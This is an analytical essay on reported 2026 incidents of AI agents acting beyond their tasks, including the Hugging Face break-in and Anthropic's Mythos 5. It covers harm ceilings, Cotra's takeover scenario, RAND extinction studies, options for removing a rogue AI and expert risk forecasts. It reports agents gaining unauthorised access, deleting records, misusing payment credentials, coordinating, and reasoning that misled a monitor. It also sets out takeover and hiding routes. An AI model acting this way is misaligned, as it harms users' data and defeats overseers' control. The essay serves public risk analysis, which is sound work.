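The first accounts may still have understated the harm. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. By September it said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The two victims Anthropic was able to reach in July had not noticed the attacks, although the earliest dated from April.

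More incidents came to light between August and October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover them.

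### What kept the harm small

Narrow aims probably explain much of it. Anthropic found that its models pursued only the exercise they had been given. The agents inside Hugging Face were looking for information about a scorer, and they gave up the search partly because they didn't find any. An intruder trying to hurt Hugging Face's users could have done much more there, since many companies build products on models they download from it.

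The harm was limited by more than the agents' aims. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. We don't know how much harm a more destructive group could have done with the same access. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the live service.

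An AI system with a narrow, even trivial, goal can also have reasons to acquire money and access. To finish its exercise, Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software library. The account required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. These attempts failed, and it eventually found a free email service. The harm an AI system does in pursuing such a goal depends on the obstacles it meets.

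Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that some of the restraint was fragile. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run just before it did something harmful. It stopped 90% of the time when they reminded it at the last moment to attack only the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement, although the newer models always correctly described their surroundings as simulated before doing harm.

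So the 2026 incidents do not establish a harm ceiling for systems with different aims. As with Hamas, anyone who relies on an attacker's aims to limit harm needs a way to notice when those aims change. AI developers can read a model's reasoning, which Israel could not do with Hamas. But Mythos 5's reasoning was misleading enough that one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, when tested on the transcript, treated the environment as simulated and missed the attack.

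### What counts as one attack

A harm ceiling applies to one attack or one actor, and the Hugging Face case makes both hard to define. About 700 agents from two models took part, with different tasks, and Hugging Face recovered some 17,600 separate actions. The agents also broke into a test application belonging to a customer of another company, and stored files in somebody else's account on a third service.

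The harm per attacker was tiny if each agent counts as one, but many of the agents' results depended on working together. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores so that the others could learn from them. A harm ceiling estimated from agents working alone would therefore have been too low for the group. Anthropic's incidents all involved agents working alone, so they provide no evidence about what a group of Claude models could do.

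It seems better to treat everything with a common cause and a shared aim as one attack, even if it hits several targets. This rule still leaves some cases unclear. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain administrator access to the same internal service. They were part of a separate test and had not joined in the original attack, but they benefited from it.

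The number of incidents depends even more on what people count. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) covers OpenAI's warnings to organisations its agents might have affected. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In November four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in California. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), refers to reports that companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of events. Its examples range from unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database to a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police. None of these numbers is a count of confirmed attacks, because an event under investigation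 may turn out to be harmless and a complaint gives only one side's case.

### What a record without a catastrophe can prove

Suppose that n independent incidents have happened and none was catastrophic. If each had the same chance p of becoming a catastrophe, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

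(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

For 80 incidents this gives 3.7%, and for the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents alone, 45%. These are upper limits, and the true chance could be far lower. Someone who thinks today's models cannot cause a catastrophe has good reason to believe the chance is far lower, but that reason comes from evidence about the models, not from the number of incidents.

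Counting more incidents lowers the upper limit on the chance that any one of them is catastrophic, but it doesn't lower the limit for the year as a whole. With 80 incidents in a year, the limit is 3.7% each, which allows about three catastrophes a year. With 10,000 incidents, it is 0.03% each, which also allows about three. A year without a catastrophe therefore rules out only rates above about three a year, however many minor incidents the developers find. Lowering the limit to one catastrophe a decade would take 30 years without a catastrophe.

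Even the 3.7% limit assumes that the incidents are independent, and they clearly are not. One supplier's mistake was behind all of Anthropic's incidents, and four of the seven runs attacked the same company. If 80 incidents fell into ten groups, and every incident in a group was bound to have the same outcome, they would count as only ten observations, and the limit would rise to 26%.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same. This year's incidents are weak evidence about models that can do much more. If an incident involving next year's models were five times as likely to become a catastrophe, the limit for 80 incidents would apply only to the old models, and the limit for the new ones would be 18%. p could also fall, since the newer Claude models behaved better in Anthropic's simulation. Either way, old incidents become weaker evidence whenever developers replace the models.

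The companies seem to think future incidents could do more harm than past ones. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told prospective investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly set task

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published her own interpretation soon after their report. In a typical case of AI cheating six months earlier, a single agent edited the files that checked its work. Compared with that, she wrote, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover starting inside an AI company.

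In Cotra's scenario, agents first secretly set up a lasting operation on the company's computers. They weaken the systems that might detect it and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the group gains control of how the next models are built. Eventually it can seize power from governments and armies that have come to depend on those models. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step by about early 2027 but did not predict a takeover by then.

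If she is right, the damage from an incident is a poor measure of how dangerous it was, because a hidden group of agents would have good reason to avoid causing damage until it no longer needed to hide. OpenAI's experience on 19 July gives her scenario some support. New agents inherited access that earlier ones had gained, apparently without anyone planning it.

Cotra's estimate of the distance to a takeover is much harder to defend. Nobody knows how far any given incident is from one, and the remaining steps look harder than those the agents managed. To take over, the agents would have to hide from people for months, keep enough computing power and stay loyal to a common goal as new models replaced old ones. The July agents were trying to fool a scorer, and OpenAI removed their known footholds within days of understanding what was happening. Cotra accepts that they made little effort to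 hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been worried about human investigators, which is plausible but untested.

Others doubt that "rogue" is the right word. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that sending messages, hiding information and influencing the scorer helped them do it. On this view, the fault lay with whoever set impossible tasks and left a route to the internet. In May, an OpenAI agent with an impossible spreadsheet task had already tried to get online. A few days later, another was missing a file and left a note asking other agents to share it.

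The agents' sacrifices for the group seem to conflict with this view, since an agent concerned only with its own task should not ruin its score to help others. But many of them already expected to fail, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its research model to work with other agents, which may explain why the agents helped each other so readily.

In July, Anthropic took a position close to the badly-set-task view, attributing its incidents more to mistakes in the set-up than to the models themselves. In September, after further experiments, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, though it still found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. A system can therefore pursue its assigned task and still be rogue in the sense that matters for public safety, because its developer has lost control of how it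 pursues that task.

If badly set tasks are the main cause, better tests and proper isolation should make such incidents rarer, and the harm should stay roughly in proportion to the agents' tasks. If Cotra is right, reported incidents may fall only because agents are getting better at hiding. Fewer reports would fit both explanations, so governments would need independent searches of the companies' systems to tell which is right.

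Those searches would also need someone with the authority to stop a test. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff responded to an alarm and found agents using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

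## Scenario exercises and expert judgement

The incidents of 2026 are poor evidence about the worst a more capable AI system could do. To study systems that don't exist yet, researchers have looked for ways an AI could kill everyone, rehearsed a crisis with government officials and asked experts for probabilities. The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, but they bear on whether the harm ceiling is below extinction and whether governments could remove a rogue population they didn't want to tolerate.

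### Whether AI could kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three RAND researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, without considering whether it would try. A disaster that left a few thousand survivors did not count, because even that few people could eventually rebuild the population.

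They ruled out nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone, but an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that pathogens might or might not be a likely extinction risk, but that the team could not rule out the possibility.

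The clearest threat came from geoengineering. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave the Earth too hot to live on. The researchers were unsure how AI would help anyone do this, and anyone making the gases would have to hide a very large chemical industry from international monitoring.

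An AI could cause extinction by any of these routes only if it aimed to, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help it or at least escaped their notice, and could keep running without people to maintain it. RAND concluded that extinction was possible, but that it would be very hard to bring about and would not happen by accident. Combining methods would make it easier. For example, a less lethal pathogen might be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived.

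The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction at any pace, by whatever method was convenient. Isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle because the AI could spend decades looking for them.

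This is a good objection to treating RAND's result as a limit on irreversible harm, which includes a permanent loss of control even if nobody dies. The comparison with 1940 is weaker because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would need robots or obedient people to do the same, so it would still have to meet most of RAND's requirements. Taking control is probably easier than killing everyone, but nobody has shown how much easier.

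Even if RAND is right, a ceiling just below extinction doesn't help anyone decide what to tolerate. A world that accepted an average of 8,000 deaths a year could tolerate an attack that killed all but 800,000 people only about once every million years.

### Ways to remove a rogue AI

A government that will not tolerate a population of rogue AIs has to get rid of it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He chose them because the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be much better if they were enough.

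The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can produce about 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably think the United States was attacking them. The explosions could also leave people without electricity while the AI restored itself from a protected backup.

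Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. The easiest target is probably the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, which depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A government could instead disconnect the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges, where networks meet, along with important undersea cables. That would disrupt most traffic, but there are more than a thousand exchanges, more than 600 existing or planned cables, and many private links. Any such shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and delete every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

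Vermeer thinks defensive AI is more promising, though still speculative. One kind would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find the rogue copies and delete them. But this second kind might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and could then escape control as well. If its makers restrict it, it might fail to stop the rogue AI.

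He concludes that the existing options are unlikely to work reliably, so preventing such a crisis is extremely important. His conclusion applies to a very capable AI that can survive without people. A population of small models on television boxes would not justify any of those options, and ordinary security work might keep their numbers low indefinitely.

### A simulated crisis meeting

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how American officials might handle an attack by rogue AI. They ran a two-hour exercise four times in 2025 with 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

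In the first half of the exercise, an unknown attacker had targeted driverless cars, drones, robots, and power and water systems, and 26 people in Los Angeles were dead. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread, but it would be very hard to seek that help while preparing for Chinese action.

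A week later in the scenario, participants learned that rogue AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They wanted to shut down the infected systems but did not know which ones to choose or whether the government could do it. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need. Some suggested that civilians could destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

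The exercise is weak evidence about how hard a rogue AI would be to defeat, because Smith and colleagues decided in advance how far the AI had spread. It is better evidence that officials had no plan. The difficulty of identifying the attacker is also realistic, since OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own test. If rogue AI were endemic, governments would face this problem repeatedly, and one wrong guess could start a war. The harm ceiling would then depend partly on how governments react.

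### When eradication costs too much

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the worst incidents into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. A response plan is useful only for the first kind. Societies have to prevent the second kind, for instance by building robots that stop working without regular authorisation from people, or power stations that staff can always switch off by hand. With such measures in place, regaining control might be extremely costly instead of impossible.

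He also proposes that a government should impose a drastic measure only when the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage the measure would do. Shutting down one data centre does little damage, so the threshold for it is low. Shutting down networks or cloud services across a region does far more, and an emergency shutdown of the power supply could kill huge numbers of people.

This is sensible, but it means that a society may have to live with a level of rogue AI that it would never have chosen. Suppose a worldwide shutdown would cost $5 trillion and have a 50% chance of permanently removing a rogue population. A government that looks ten years ahead should order it only if the population does more than $1 trillion of damage a year. It should not order the shutdown if the damage is $500 billion a year, even though that is more than 20 times the cybercrime losses reported to the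 FBI in 2025. If better preparation cut the cost of a shutdown to $1 trillion, the threshold would fall to $200 billion a year.

The chance that a shutdown succeeds could be well below 50%. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could hide pieces of itself on household devices, along with a simple program that monitors the news. When reports suggest the shutdown is ending, the program restarts the AI. Governments would have to find every hidden copy or keep some restrictions in place permanently.

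The calculation also leaves out irreversible harm. If the population had even a small chance of causing such harm each year, removing it could be worth far more than $5 trillion. But officials could measure the yearly damage and only guess at the chance of irreversible harm, so they would probably act too late. The best time to remove a rogue population is while it is small, but at that stage it has done little damage to justify the cost.

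### The case for a managed equilibrium

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument for managing AI's dangers as they arise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They argue that companies and governments adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes could kill people, and that this leaves time to find and fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access. They would put more effort into making society resilient than into stopping AI from spreading.

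A rogue AI does not have to wait for a company to adopt it, though. Slow adoption would leave it fewer important systems to take over, but it could break into the existing ones as soon as it had the skill. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because such events are too uncertain for extra intelligence to help much. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. That may not be the large advantage Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but the limit they expected now looks doubtful.

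Defenders should also have far more computing power than a rogue population that has to steal or rent its computers. Vermeer thinks this advantage might even make up for the restrictions needed to keep a hunter under control. Participants in discussions held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) expected AI to help defenders find and fix software flaws, but also to strengthen attacks that deceive people. More computing power is less useful against deception, because these attacks succeed when a person believes the message.

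The greater difficulty is that whoever controls the data centres has the advantage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's clusters. If defenders rely on thousands of AI agents to watch their networks, some of those agents could go rogue themselves, and they would already have the computing power and the passwords.

Another argument for an equilibrium is that a rogue AI has a strong motive to leave industry intact, because the AI would soon break down without people to maintain it. But this motive restrains only an AI that plans ahead. One that is determined to finish a task might cause a blackout without considering the consequences. An AI that does plan ahead could try to become less dependent on people. RAND warns that a software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI, though it notes that existing security practices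 could reduce this danger if people applied them properly. Dependence on people is also a poor guarantee that the AI would treat them well, since slave owners depend on slaves and still mistreat them.

Resilience is the most practical part of the case. Spare transformers, food reserves and manual controls would limit the damage from a rogue AI, as well as from storms, wars and accidents. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a superintelligence would also protect people from a criminal or hostile state that had one. Resilience would also make a shutdown less harmful, so governments could act earlier.

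Governments may not build resilience in time. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on their findings. AI capabilities can double within months, while stockpiling electrical transformers takes years. Threats that seem under control also get less funding, as Israel's experience with Hamas suggests. Resilience could keep up with attackers, but this would require steady spending on disasters that have not happened.

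### Denying the means of mass harm

States tolerate small terrorist attacks but try to keep nuclear and biological weapons away from terrorists altogether. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the policy on weapons to AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments track advanced AI chips as they do nuclear material, protect the weights of powerful models from theft, and require safeguards that stop models from helping terrorists. Its particular concern is fields such as biological weapons, where attackers have a natural advantage that giving everyone the same AI would not offset. It argues that rival states would deter each other. If one seemed close to building a superintelligence that it might use to dominate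 the others or might fail to control, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. The strategy also covers economic and military competition.

The restrictions are aimed mainly at human terrorists, but they would hinder a rogue AI too. If every large cluster of chips had a known owner, an escaped population of AIs could not easily rent or assemble one. Protecting weights would also make it harder for the most capable models to escape.

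Chips and weights are much harder to restrict than uranium. Several open-weight models can already copy themselves, and one of them needs only a single data-centre chip. Restrictions would therefore have the most effect on the largest models, and less each time smaller models caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor add that concentrating AI in a few companies creates new dangers, because a failure at one of them could affect everyone. The threat of sabotage could also start the kind of war it is meant to prevent.

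Governments seem increasingly willing to restrict AI. In June 2026, the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. But experts are less sure that law can do much. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a survey of 24 American specialists in early 2025. They were pessimistic about most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered, and grew more pessimistic over three rounds.

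It may be easier to restrict the physical means of catastrophe. An AI that can design a pathogen still needs someone to make the DNA, and one trying to heat the planet needs chemical plants. Controls at these points work whether the attacker is a terrorist, a state or a rogue AI, and they don't become useless when a new model appears. But they don't prevent a catastrophe that needs only computers, such as an AI company's own models taking control of it.

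### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 members from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them about catastrophes caused by AI that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In September it asked four leading AI models similar questions.

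The first three columns of figures in the table are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The last column converts them into each person's yearly risk of death between 2031 and 2050, assuming that the hazard is constant over those years and that exactly 10% of people die.

| Forecasters and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk of death, 2031–2050 |
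|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Four AI models, no assumption about progress | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 1 in 3,500 |

The experts' forecasts are below the regulators' usual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year if progress is slow, and about twice that limit if progress is rapid. All of them are far above the acceptable level of 1 in a million. Some of this risk probably comes from people misusing AI, so the share due to rogue AI is smaller. But the experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face.

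The experts' median hazard in the rapid scenario roughly halves after 2050, from about 0.2% a year to 0.1%. The decline is in the right direction for a threat that a society hopes to live with, but it is much too slow to keep the total risk low.

Individual forecasts vary widely. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, AI experts worried about the technology put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons at length but hardly changed their minds.

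Surveys also disagree because they define catastrophe differently. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years intolerable.

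MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a catastrophe in its survey could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or serious damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. A $100 billion loss would be about ten times the loss from NotPetya, and people would recover from it. The survey also reports averages instead of medians, so a few very worried experts can raise the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

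In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult test, but only to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. If such an epidemic killed 7 million people, Cirillo and Taleb's average, a 0.3% chance would mean 21,000 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance would mean 105,000.

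Most of those experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Similar mistakes are common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but in the 2022 tournament superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and experts 8.6%.

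People who underestimated progress probably also gave too little weight to the rapid scenario, which is a reason to raise their forecasts of catastrophe. But those who predicted progress best aren't necessarily right about the danger, since someone can correctly predict that a model will pass a test and be wrong about whether defenders will cope with it. The AI models have no better record of forecasting the danger. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how well the models' success on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones, and there has been no AI-caused catastrophe against which to score anyone's forecast.
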